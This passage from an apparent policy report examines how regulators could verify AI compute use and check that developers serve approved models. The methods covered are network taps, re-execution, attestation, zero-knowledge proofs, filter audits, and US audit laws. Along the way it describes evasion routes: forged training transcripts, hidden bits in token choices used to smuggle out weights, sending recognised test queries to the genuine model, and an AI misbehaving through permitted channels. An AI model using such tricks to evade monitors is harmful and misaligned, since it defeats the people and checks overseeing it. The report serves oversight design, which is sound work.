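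In experiments, these methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including every published attack on proof of learning. This is good evidence that they work against known forgeries, but a developer with billions of dollars at stake can look for new ones in private. Shavit wanted a method with a provable minimum cost of forgery but left this to future work. Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still listed detecting data and code built to fool re-execution as an open problem.

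### Recording the cables

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) avoids relying on logging features inside AI chips, because new hardware takes years to arrive and a government cannot easily prove that a rival's chip contains no hidden circuits. Researchers have built sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya considers an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, and assumes that each has the best hackers in the world and the help of all its companies.

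The main instrument is the network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. On optical fibre, a splitter made of two fused strands of glass can copy the traffic, and an inspector can examine the splitter under a microscope. Taps are common in finance, and Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to capture the traffic of its Frankfurt exchange. Cankaya would put taps on the links between a group of AI chips and everything outside it, and the verifier would receive only hashes of the traffic.

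The tap sees a customer's question and the model's answer as part of one continuous stream, mixed with file transfers, maintenance commands and other customers' requests. It cuts the stream into groups of packets, hashes each group and sends the hashes out on a separate fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the developer a copy of what the tap sends. The developer computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and can confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. Each side records the arrival time itself, because a rigged tap could hide information in the last digits of a timestamp.

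The developer stores the traffic and writes a manifest listing the hashes for each question and answer. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that each token of a streamed answer carries about 200 bytes of overhead. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this overhead comes to 80 gigabytes a second, or about 7 petabytes a day. They still consider the storage a negligible part of a data centre's cost.

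Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to a sealed evaluation environment inside the data centre. The developer must supply the matching traffic, the manifest entry and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation. The environment contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party, all with different hardware and software. Each cluster reassembles the question and answer, checks them against the hashes, repeats the calculation and tests the result against the rules, for instance by checking whether an approved model wrote the answer.

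The clusters then compare their verdicts. If the verdicts match and the record complies, the environment may release only the hashes that the verifier already had. If the clusters find a violation, the environment can release the hashes of the suspicious data, so the verifier knows where to investigate without having read the customer's question.

The developer fails the challenge outright, before the clusters reach a verdict, if it cannot produce the traffic or produces traffic with the wrong hash. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the cause could be a false manifest or a technical fault, so someone has to investigate. If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the environment. But the verifier could make its cluster disagree on purpose to signal one bit about the data the cluster has processed, so the two sides have to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

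This design is less ready for licensing training runs than the example suggests. During training, most traffic passes between chips and never crosses the outer boundary, so the verifier would need taps inside the cluster. Cankaya expects so much traffic there that the taps could record only random samples. In a reply to a reader, he suggests verifying the use of finished models first, and relying on audits of those models until training verification is ready.

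### Guards, inspections and the cost target

A tap is useless if the developer can run another cable around it. Cankaya's draft therefore assumes continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the taps' wiring, and everyone who enters and the equipment they touch. Sensors would detect suspicious radio signals and sounds, since computers can send messages through either. Inspectors would check random samples of the optical parts, sensors and seals, and would confirm who made each device. Each side would still distrust any chip that its own country had not made, however carefully it inspected the chip.

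A national licensing authority would probably need less than this, since it may trust chips that a hostile government would not. It would still need permanent access to the building, far more than an annual visit.

The draft sets a cost target of less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For 200,000 H100s at $30,000 each, or $6 billion in total, those limits are $600 million and $60 million. Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months instead of years. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet these goals. His estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic is at most 100 times the volume of customers' requests and answers, but he lists the actual composition of the traffic as an open question.

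### Why repeating a calculation gives different numbers

The order in which a chip adds numbers can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. If the chip subtracts first, then adds 1, the answer is 1. An AI model adds up thousands of numbers at a time, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software version, how many chips share the work and how many requests they process together. Some programs add results in whatever order they arrive, so two runs on the same machine can differ.

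Because these differences build up during training, Shavit's check accepts a repeated segment if the two sets of weights are less than a small distance, ε, apart. A dishonest developer can use that margin to shift the weights in the same direction in every segment. Over 1,000 segments, these shifts could add up to 1,000 × ε, though later training might undo some of them.

With network taps, the margin could let a developer smuggle out data. At each step a model chooses among several likely tokens, and small numerical differences can change which one it picks. A verifier that tolerates these differences cannot tell whether the developer chose some tokens deliberately to encode a secret message. Cankaya and colleagues use a figure from earlier research of about 0.1 hidden bits per token. At the 200,000-chip site, with every chip answering requests at full speed, that would be 40 million bits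 a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The developer could also hide information in the timing of fake hardware failures, but at normal failure rates that would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

The obvious remedy is to make the repetition exact. Cankaya argues that this is possible if the developer records the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. A program could then imitate the original order of additions on different hardware. He has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model.

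One reader objected that exact repetition requires every component, from the mathematical libraries to the data pipeline, to behave identically, and that any software update could break it. Cankaya replied that popular programs for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions. He added that developers want this anyway because it makes reinforcement learning more stable, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published such software for its V4 model. The reader conceded the point for finished models but not for training, which is also the harder case for a licence.

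Imitating an AI chip in software also takes a lot of compute. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that it takes around 10,000 times as much as the original calculation. Sampling could make this practical, since repeating one request in a million would take 1% of the original compute. Repeating a long stretch of training in software would be much harder.

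Exact repetition would still miss secret work that has a very short result. A developer could run hidden computations for a month to find out which of two model designs works better, then send out the answer in one bit. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their device cannot stop this and that the verifier would also need to check how busy the chips were.

### Purpose-built hardware

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) would place the verifier's equipment much closer to the computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes them as security devices that both sides have examined, attached to AI chips to read the data passing between the chips. Earlier versions of the proposal emphasised tamper-proof servers that would refuse to run work that breaks the rules.

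With such a lock, a licence condition would no longer depend only on deterrence. Chips could slow themselves down unless they regularly received a signed confirmation of compliance, so even a hidden data centre would soon lose most of its value. But whoever controlled the confirmations could shut down a competitor's or another country's data centres. The study mentions requiring several parties to approve any such action, and a milder option in which the verifier can see the confirmations but not block them.

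| | Weight snapshots | Network taps | FlexHEGs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Slices of the model from randomly chosen chips | Hashes of all traffic that crosses the boundary | Data passing between chips |
| Source of the evidence | Firmware on the developer's chips | Taps outside the chips | Security devices attached to the chips |
| New equipment | Chips with secure logging, trusted clusters | Taps, sensors, evaluation clusters | Redesigned hardware around the chips for the strongest versions |
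| Main weakness | Forged transcripts and exempt chips | Secret work with a short result | Tampering, and misuse of the lock |

The record of security features inside chips is a reason for caution about both Shavit's firmware and any lock built into the chip itself. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable features. Hardware faults can usually be fixed only by replacing the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion by the study's figures. Shavit answers that an attacker usually has to damage the chip physically, and an inspector can find the damage afterwards. Inspection works well against drilling or rewiring but much less well against a fault that the manufacturer built in.

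### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* places such designs in a framework of six layers. Its authors believe that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the other five:

1. Security features in AI chips, which would sign records of what each chip ran.
2. Network taps, with trusted computers to analyse the traffic.
3. Analogue sensors that measure quantities such as power use, combined with partial re-execution.
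4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence services.

Shavit's snapshots belong mainly to the chip layer, although his re-execution step appears among the sensors. Cankaya's draft and FlexHEGs are versions of the network layer. Taps at the outer boundary would miss a secret run that sends nothing out, but the sensors would cover this gap because the run still uses electricity. The verifier would estimate how much power and time the declared work should take and look for use that exceeds the estimate by more than the margin of error.

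The study describes the layers as largely independent. The claim is convincing for the staff-based layers, which can also expose attempts to defeat the technical ones. Someone has to find the flaw in the firmware or swap the chips, and many people work on large models. Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors. The claim is less convincing for taps and sensors, because both may depend on trusted clusters that repeat the developer's calculations. If they do, a forgery that passes this check would weaken both layers.

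According to the paper, states will probably be able to get around the chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner.

### What exists so far

By the summer of 2026, researchers had tested some of the parts but had not demonstrated a complete system. Commercial taps work at large scale in finance and telecommunications. In 2020, a group at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to act as an "active warden", which removes hidden messages from the addressing information and timing of network traffic. Cankaya's draft calls for a version hardwired into simple circuits, which nobody had built.

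Cankaya and colleagues had tested their own device only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. They consider the gap an engineering problem, since the Rice switch reached that speed and a single server at Google can process 37 gigabits a second in software. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The British firm Amodo Design was testing whether splitters leave enough light for the fastest links inside data centres.

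The evaluation environment is further from ready. The most similar systems are those that nuclear inspectors developed to examine a warhead's radiation and reveal only a yes or no. They perform one narrow task, whereas the environment for AI has to run large models and changing software. Cankaya's fallback is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing anything about the inputs. In one test, proving a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one chip. That is fast enough to check a sample of requests to a small model, but too slow to check a training run.

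Shavit presented his scheme as a high-level design with a list of unsolved problems, and Choi and colleagues' experiments address only one of them. Funding for purpose-built hardware has been modest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

### Objections to the tap design

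Several readers of Cankaya's draft doubted that the verifier could act on what it found. Some rules, such as a ban on using AI for fraud, concern the purpose of a computation, and the draft would leave judgements about purpose to AI programs that inspect the records. These programs will raise false alarms, and a cheating developer could make its violations look like false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore both. Cankaya accepts that the two sides need a procedure for settling whether each alarm came from error or malice, but he does not say what it would be. The objection is much weaker for a rule about which model the developer may run, because exact re-execution shows clearly whether the developer complied. A licensing authority should therefore write conditions of that kind where it can.

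Another reader asked whether the design would forbid training across several data centres, since information leaving one site might reach unmonitored chips. Cankaya would treat each site separately and record random samples of the traffic between them. He also expects very large sites to make such runs unnecessary, but that would not stop a violator from splitting a run deliberately. The method also assumes that the verifier knows about every site, which the draft leaves to chip tracking.

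Developers have their own reason to object, because the verifier's machines in the evaluation environment would handle their weights and their customers' data. The draft concedes that leaking even a few bits could do harm. Cankaya replies that the environment may be as small as three server racks, which guards can protect far more strictly than a whole data centre. But every monitored data centre would need its own racks, and each set could leak. Sharing environments between data centres would leave fewer to guard, but developers would have to let encrypted copies of their secrets leave the data centre.

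One reader pointed out that the draft considers only dishonest people. An AI model that misbehaves through permitted channels would produce traffic with correct hashes, and the threat of a penalty might not deter it. Cankaya did not answer this in the discussion. The taps would at least preserve a record that neither the developer nor the model could rewrite without changing the hashes, so investigators could reconstruct what the model had sent and received.

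## Checking that the model in use is the approved one

Suppose a licence approves version 3 of a closed model, together with its hidden instructions and a filter that blocks help with breaking into computers. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells answers over the internet. A customer receives only text, which does not show whether it came from version 3, a cheaper model, or a version 4 that no authority has reviewed.

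Most research on this problem is about companies that sell access to one model but run a cheaper one to save money. A licensing authority would probably worry more about a developer running an unapproved model that may be more capable or have fewer restrictions. Some methods deter only developers that want to save computation, so they would work less well for enforcing a licence.

| Method | What the verifier needs | What the developer has to do |
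| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical comparison | A customer account and a reference copy of version 3 | Provide the reference copy |
| Recomputation | The approved weights, and the prompt, settings and random seed of each sampled response | Keep these records |
| Attestation | The hash of the approved weights and a way to check the chip's signature | Run the model on secure hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A public commitment to the approved model | Produce a proof for each response the verifier wants to check |

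### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describe a test that uses 200 ordinary requests. The auditor runs the approved model over each returned answer and calculates how improbable each token was. The "surprise" of a token, s, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the approved model gives it. If h is the average surprise to expect at that point and v is its variance, the score for the whole answer is

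z = Σ(s − h) / √(Σv)

Answers from the approved model should score near zero, and scores above 3 should be rare. But honest companies serve the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the 200 scores are centred on zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor runs the same procedure on the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings. The thresholds in the experiment were between five and eight answers out of 200.

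The researchers ran the test on 26 apparently honest services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and none had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To measure detection, they mixed real answers from other models into the genuine model's answers. The table gives the detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B with the services' default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Substitute | 5% of traffic | 10% | 25% |
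| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The bottom row matters most for a licence, because an unapproved version 4 would probably resemble version 3 as closely as successive Qwen releases resemble each other. The other provider's copy of the old release was much easier to detect, presumably because of how that company served it. An audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one chip, so neither fees nor computing time would prevent frequent audits.

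The developer of a closed model would have to give the auditor the weights or let the auditor do the scoring on the developer's premises. *KBF* (2026) avoids both by comparing a reseller's answers with those of the official service. That would help a developer check its resellers, but it would not help an authority that suspects the official service itself.

### Recomputing sampled responses

A verifier with more access can check the specific tokens in a response. At each step, the model scores every possible token, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed should get nearly the same tokens.

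Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measure the remaining differences. If the verifier would have picked token a and the developer returned token b, the difference is

d = (score of a + noise for a) − (score of b + noise for b)

When the tokens match, d is zero. Rounding differences between machines occasionally change a token, but usually only when two totals are almost equal, so d stays small. A different model produces large values of d more often, which the verifier detects by averaging d over many tokens.

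The researchers tested three models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights, generating about a million tokens for each of nine configurations. Over 98% of tokens matched between honest machines. The researchers could distinguish a copy with its weights compressed to 4 bits each from the original within 300 tokens. Their measure of separation, on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.999 when counting only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest samples. Smaller changes, such as compressing the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

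This method requires no extra computation from the developer. The verifier also works faster than the original machine, because it can process a finished response all at once instead of one token at a time.

A second version of the test compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. However, a developer could pass this test by writing an answer with any model, then running the approved model over the finished text and saving the resulting record. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this removes the saving from using a cheaper model, but a developer hiding version 4 might gladly accept that. A licence should therefore rely on the version that checks the tokens against the seed, and the developer must fix the seed before generating the answer.

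Recomputation requires the model's weights and hidden instructions, which ordinary customers of a closed model don't have, so it is a method for an authority or its auditor. The verifier could do it in the kind of sealed environment proposed for network taps, and commitments would prevent the developer from rewriting the records afterwards.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area that measures the software loaded into it and signs the result with a key built into the hardware. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the protected area hashes the weights at startup and signs the hash together with a fresh random number. The design also ties each output to the hidden instructions used. A customer could compare the hash with the one in the licence without seeing the weights.

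*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) measured how long such checks take. Checking the signature took about 5 milliseconds in all but the slowest 5% of sessions, and setting up the encrypted connection took another 4. Requests typically took more than three seconds, so the delay was negligible. But the secure hardware ran a gateway that forwarded requests to an outside provider. The signature proved which gateway software was running, but the name of the model still came from the provider.

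A detection rate is less meaningful for attestation than for a statistical test, because a hash either matches or it doesn't. To cheat, a developer has to break the hardware or answer some requests outside it. Customers can prevent the second method if their software automatically rejects every answer without a valid signature.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that none of four large vendors (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) offered attested answers through its API. He expects this to be possible within two or three years if a regulator requires it, since the main obstacle is which products the vendors choose to offer. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that attestation requires trust in the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that it does not extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. Having to trust the chip maker is a less serious problem for a national regulator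 than for a foreign government, but the record of broken security features is a problem for both.

### Proving the computation without showing it

A developer can use zero-knowledge proofs, which keep the inputs secret, to show that it is using the approved model. It first publishes a commitment to the approved weights, then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The verifier can check the proof with far less work than repeating the calculation.

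In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved Qwen2.5-32B's computation on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one chip. That proof costs 6.4 cents at public prices. Across the tests, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation, and checking one takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core. The chance that a false proof passes is about 1 in 2^103. An honest proof always passes if the developer serves exactly the version of the model that the system can prove.

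The proof system needs whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model's output. With the random choice of tokens turned off, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The whole-number version would therefore need separate testing and approval under a licence. Solberg's proofs also leak enough information about the weights to reveal a closed model after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends the system for open models.

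Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg reports that it has produced proofs for answers from a model with 400 billion weights, but that by default each proof covers only one token and that FlashProve does not check the random choice of tokens.

Other systems also trade assurance for speed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, with slowdowns of roughly 10 to 1,000 times where reported. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts checking time to about 12 milliseconds by opening only a small part of the calculation. It replaces the usual cryptographic assumptions with an assumption about how separable different models' internal values are, and its proofs reveal some of the weights.

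Song's design proves random pieces of the calculation and leaves the production software unchanged. With the default settings, the developer can compute just under half of each answer incorrectly, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. When half the pieces are bad, the chance that 105 random samples all miss them is 1 in 2^105, so even a developer that tried 2^64 times would almost certainly fail. Lowering the tolerance from half to a tenth requires 691 samples instead of 105 in each of three groups, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

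Song set the default tolerance to catch developers who switch to a cheaper model to save money, since that affects nearly the whole answer. A licence needs a lower tolerance, because a few sentences from an unapproved model could contain the dangerous part. The design is also at an early stage. Song works alone, the test on a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of chip time, and he still has to prove that the fastest version hides everything it should.

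### When only a small share of traffic is affected

If the developer sends 1% of requests to version 4 at random, a verifier who samples 299 responses has a 95% chance of getting at least one from version 4, but still has to recognise it.

Statistical comparison has trouble detecting a developer who replaces only a small share of answers, because it judges the whole batch. When the developer replaces 5% of answers, a batch of 200 contains ten substitutes on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. Yet the test detected the other provider's copy of the old Qwen release only 19% of the time, because too few answers scored above 3 to exceed the threshold. Ten independent audits would raise the chance of detecting it at least once to 88%, with a false-alarm rate of at most about 2% for the honest Qwen services in that experiment. Repetition would hardly help against the copy on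 the developer's platform, which the test missed every time at this share. If the developer replaces only 1% of answers, a batch contains two substitutes on average, well below any of the thresholds.

A verifier can use recomputation to test each response separately if the response is long enough. If the test flags 1% of honest responses, a sample of 299 would produce about three false alarms, and the test would also flag about three responses from version 4. The verifier would need to follow up on all six or so, perhaps by repeating their calculations exactly.

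All of this assumes that the sample resembles real traffic. A developer could use version 4 only for software companies or at night, and an auditor with one ordinary account might never see it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could also recognise unusual test questions and send them to the genuine model. The verifier should therefore draw its sample from the records of all customers' traffic, after the developer has committed to those records.

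The verifier can avoid sampling if every answer has to come with an attestation or a proof. With Solberg's system, proving every answer would multiply the developer's computation by more than 40. Proving a random 1% of answers would add only 41% to 50%, but the verifier would have to choose those answers after the developer had sent them, and the sampling formula would apply again.

### What counts as the same model

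Honest companies also change what customers get when they rewrite hidden instructions, fix bugs, add web search, compress weights to save memory or send easy questions to a smaller model. In Mei and colleagues' experiment, the test flagged a service that openly added its own instructions in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. It almost never flagged three Qwen services that used weights compressed to 4 bits, so it missed a change that a licence might forbid.

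A model can give noticeably different results even with the same weights and settings. Karvonen and colleagues found that switching from one popular program for running models to another changed the results about as much as compressing the model's working memory did. They concluded that users have to decide which differences are acceptable. Under a licence, the authority has to make that decision before testing starts.

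"The developer shall serve version 3" is therefore too vague to check. Song's list of what a developer should commit to is a good basis for something more exact. It includes the weights, number formats, hidden instructions, sampling rules and the rules for stopping an answer. A condition might read:

> Every answer sold under this name must come from a configuration in the licence register. An entry contains hashes of the weights, number format, hidden instructions, sampling rules, tool definitions, filters and routing rules. The developer must register a configuration before using it, and must keep for 90 days the records needed to recompute any answer.

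The authority could require new approval for changes to the weights or filters, but only registration for changes to the instructions. Chinese providers decide for themselves whether an update is important enough to need a new assessment. With a register, using any unlisted configuration is a violation, however small the change.

Routing and tool use need their own records. If the service chooses among three models, all three must be in the register, and the log must show which one answered each request. If the model searched the web, the verifier needs the pages the model received, because the same search may give different results a month later. The licence condition should also name the reference software, the test and the alarm threshold, so that the developer can run the same check before the verifier does.

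The developer could also attach a signed receipt to each answer, similar to those in *AEX* (2026), which link a request and its output to the signer. Including the configuration's hash would not prove that this configuration ran, because the developer writes the receipt. But if recomputation later contradicts the receipt, the authority has a false statement signed by the developer.

### Testing filters, including for exempt customers

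A hash of the weights does not cover the filter, which is often separate software. According to Ansari, Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, and Google lets customers adjust the blocking threshold for four kinds of harmful content. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that the customer's program has to call, while Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers and reports refusals to the customer's program. Customers as well as developers can therefore affect whether a filter is on, so a licence should specify which filters the customer may change.

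To test the filter on an ordinary account, the verifier first runs a set of forbidden requests through a reference copy of the filter, then sends three of them, chosen at random, to the service. If the reference copy blocks 95% of the set, the chance that the same filter would miss all three is about 1 in 8,000, so three misses are good evidence that the service's filter is off or different. A refusal is weaker evidence that the filter is on, because the model itself may have refused. The verifier can tell which one stopped the answer if the service reports it, or if some of the requests are ones that the model would answer without the filter.

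Some customers, such as security companies that test their clients' systems, may have permission to use the model without a filter. An auditor using an ordinary account cannot see how many customers have such an exemption. The developer should keep a register that lists the customer, filter, reason and end date for each exemption. The verifier can then take the full list of paying customers from the billing records and compare each customer's settings with the register. Software can check every customer, so the verifier does not need to sample.

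The settings still come from the developer's own records, so the verifier should also send unannounced test requests through the accounts of randomly chosen customers. If 1% of customers have an unregistered exemption, testing 299 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Recomputing the filter's decisions on a sample of real traffic would show whether the developer turned the filter off between tests.

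Ansari cites evidence that training a model further can disable its built-in safeguards, so another check is needed where customers are allowed to do this. Each retrained copy should have its own entry in the register. Filters outside the model can survive retraining, so the developer should keep them on its own servers.

A proof or attestation of the model does not automatically cover its filter. Song's first version leaves out separate classifiers, although a developer could commit to each one as another model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using FlexHEGs to decrypt a model only when the required safeguards are in place. Turning off the filter would then stop the model from running, but FlexHEGs are still a design.

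### Use inside the company

An outsider cannot buy an account for a model that only employees use. The public reports that the law requires are also much less detailed than the records needed for recomputation.

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. They say California still has to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research,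 which would happen mainly through internal use.

Ansari cites a legal analysis which found that the EU's AI Act applies to internal use with only narrow exceptions, but he considers the practical duties undeveloped. The Act's introductory text exempts models used for purely internal processes under certain conditions, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Developers of those models must assess risks and report serious incidents, but the Act does not require them to report regularly on internal use specifically.

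California can check whether a developer's summary arrived on time and is consistent with the developer's later statements. For example, if a developer discloses in a July safety report that employees had been using a model since March, officials can look for an assessment from that period. The summary does not show how many people used the model or what they did with it.

A licence could require the developer to register the hash of each new model before anyone uses it, and to log internal sessions the same way as public ones. The verifier could then compare the date of first use with the date of the assessment, and recompute a sample of sessions to check that the logged model was the one in use.

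Sessions on unlogged machines would be difficult to find by accounting for chip time. At the 2,000 tokens per second per chip assumed in the network tap example, 1,000 chips could generate about 170 billion tokens a day. Those chips would be only 0.5% of a 200,000-chip site, and a verifier could leave a larger share of chip time than that unexplained and still rule out a training run of 10^25 operations.

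Employees may know about internal use of an unapproved model. If 5% of the technical staff work with one, 59 random interviews have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only half of those people would admit it, 119 interviews are needed for the same chance of an admission. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes interviews as relatively simple but says their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how well the people involved can lie. Interviews may also miss internal use that involves very few people. For example, a company could leave AI agents to run experiments overnight without most of its staff knowing.

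## Annual audits in Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act

An outsider who wants to recompute a developer's answers or interview its staff needs a legal right to enter the company and see its records. American lawmakers have mostly tried to create that right through annual audits by private firms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, requires such audits from 1 January 2028. California and New York also have frontier AI laws, but neither state requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

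The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require similar audits nationwide. The biggest developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the federal government licenses to assess them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, who introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. It went to two House committees and, like the Sanders and Casar bill, will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

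### Which developers need an audit, and who does it

Both texts apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training by the same developer, but they set different financial thresholds for audits. Illinois requires an audit if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act requires one if, over the previous 36 months, revenue exceeded $50 million and spending on AI development reached $1 billion. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on AI development and had $100 million in revenue over those 36 months would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois.

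In both cases the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, neither firm may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. These rules leave some room for bias. The ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm, but individual staff members' conflicts only have to be disclosed in the report, so a former employee who still owns the developer's shares could apparently take part. The developer can also hire a different firm the next year if it dislikes the report. Experiments with pollution auditors have tested how much this kind of dependence on the client matters.

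Large developers must also register each year. In Illinois, from 2027, they cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid a fee. The fine for violations is $1,000 a day. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule with a $10,000 fine. These rules differ from a licence in that the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither text lets officials refuse a complete statement on the grounds that the model is unsafe.

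### What the auditor sees and who reads the report

Illinois auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer published. The FRONTIER Act extends access to records, personnel and systems, and requires it to be timely. An Illinois auditor who wants to question an engineer or test the live service may therefore have to persuade the developer that "materials" covers this. Both texts let the developer restrict note-taking and copying and keep the review on its own premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets but make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

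The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The developer decides what to redact, though it must describe and justify each redaction. It can remove anything necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, which might cover the details of a failed safeguard. Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the redacted copy, and the state's act gives them no right to the full one on request. The FRONTIER Act's audit clause has the same limit, but another clause requires the developer to send an unredacted copy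 of any redacted publication to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the system.

An unfavourable audit report has no automatic consequence in Illinois. The attorney general can sue a developer that failed to follow its own risk plan, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Illinois act provides no power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act caps fines at $1 million per violation per day, and a court could also order the developer to comply.

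### Following a plan and having a good plan

The audits are based on the developer's "frontier AI framework", its written plan for managing catastrophic risks. Both texts define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, committing serious crimes unsupervised, or evading human control.

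Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model's hacking ability every six months. A compliance auditor checks whether the tests took place on time and whether the developer acted on the results as promised. The developer can pass even if the model improves so fast that six months is too long to wait. An auditor judging adequacy would ask whether the interval, the test and the response are good enough to keep the risk low.

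Compliance audits can even reward weak plans. A company that misses three of its promised weekly tests has deviated from its framework, even though it tests far more often than a company that promises one test a year and carries it out. Illinois fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer will advise them to promise less. The Illinois act lists ten topics that a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for most of them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements, so the same kind of audit would show more than whether a developer had kept promises it chose for itself.

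Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs judge adequacy, but only for "very large" developers, which had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the June draft on which the bill is based, which would have required all large developers to hire an IVO. A developer with $4 billion in revenue over three years would now need only the compliance audit.

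| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act IVO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main question | Did the developer meet its legal duties, including following its framework? | Did it follow its framework? | Are its framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, personnel and systems | The same, unredacted and on request |
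| First reader | Developer | Developer | Developer and Under Secretary at the same time |
| Largest fine for the developer | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

### How an IVO would work

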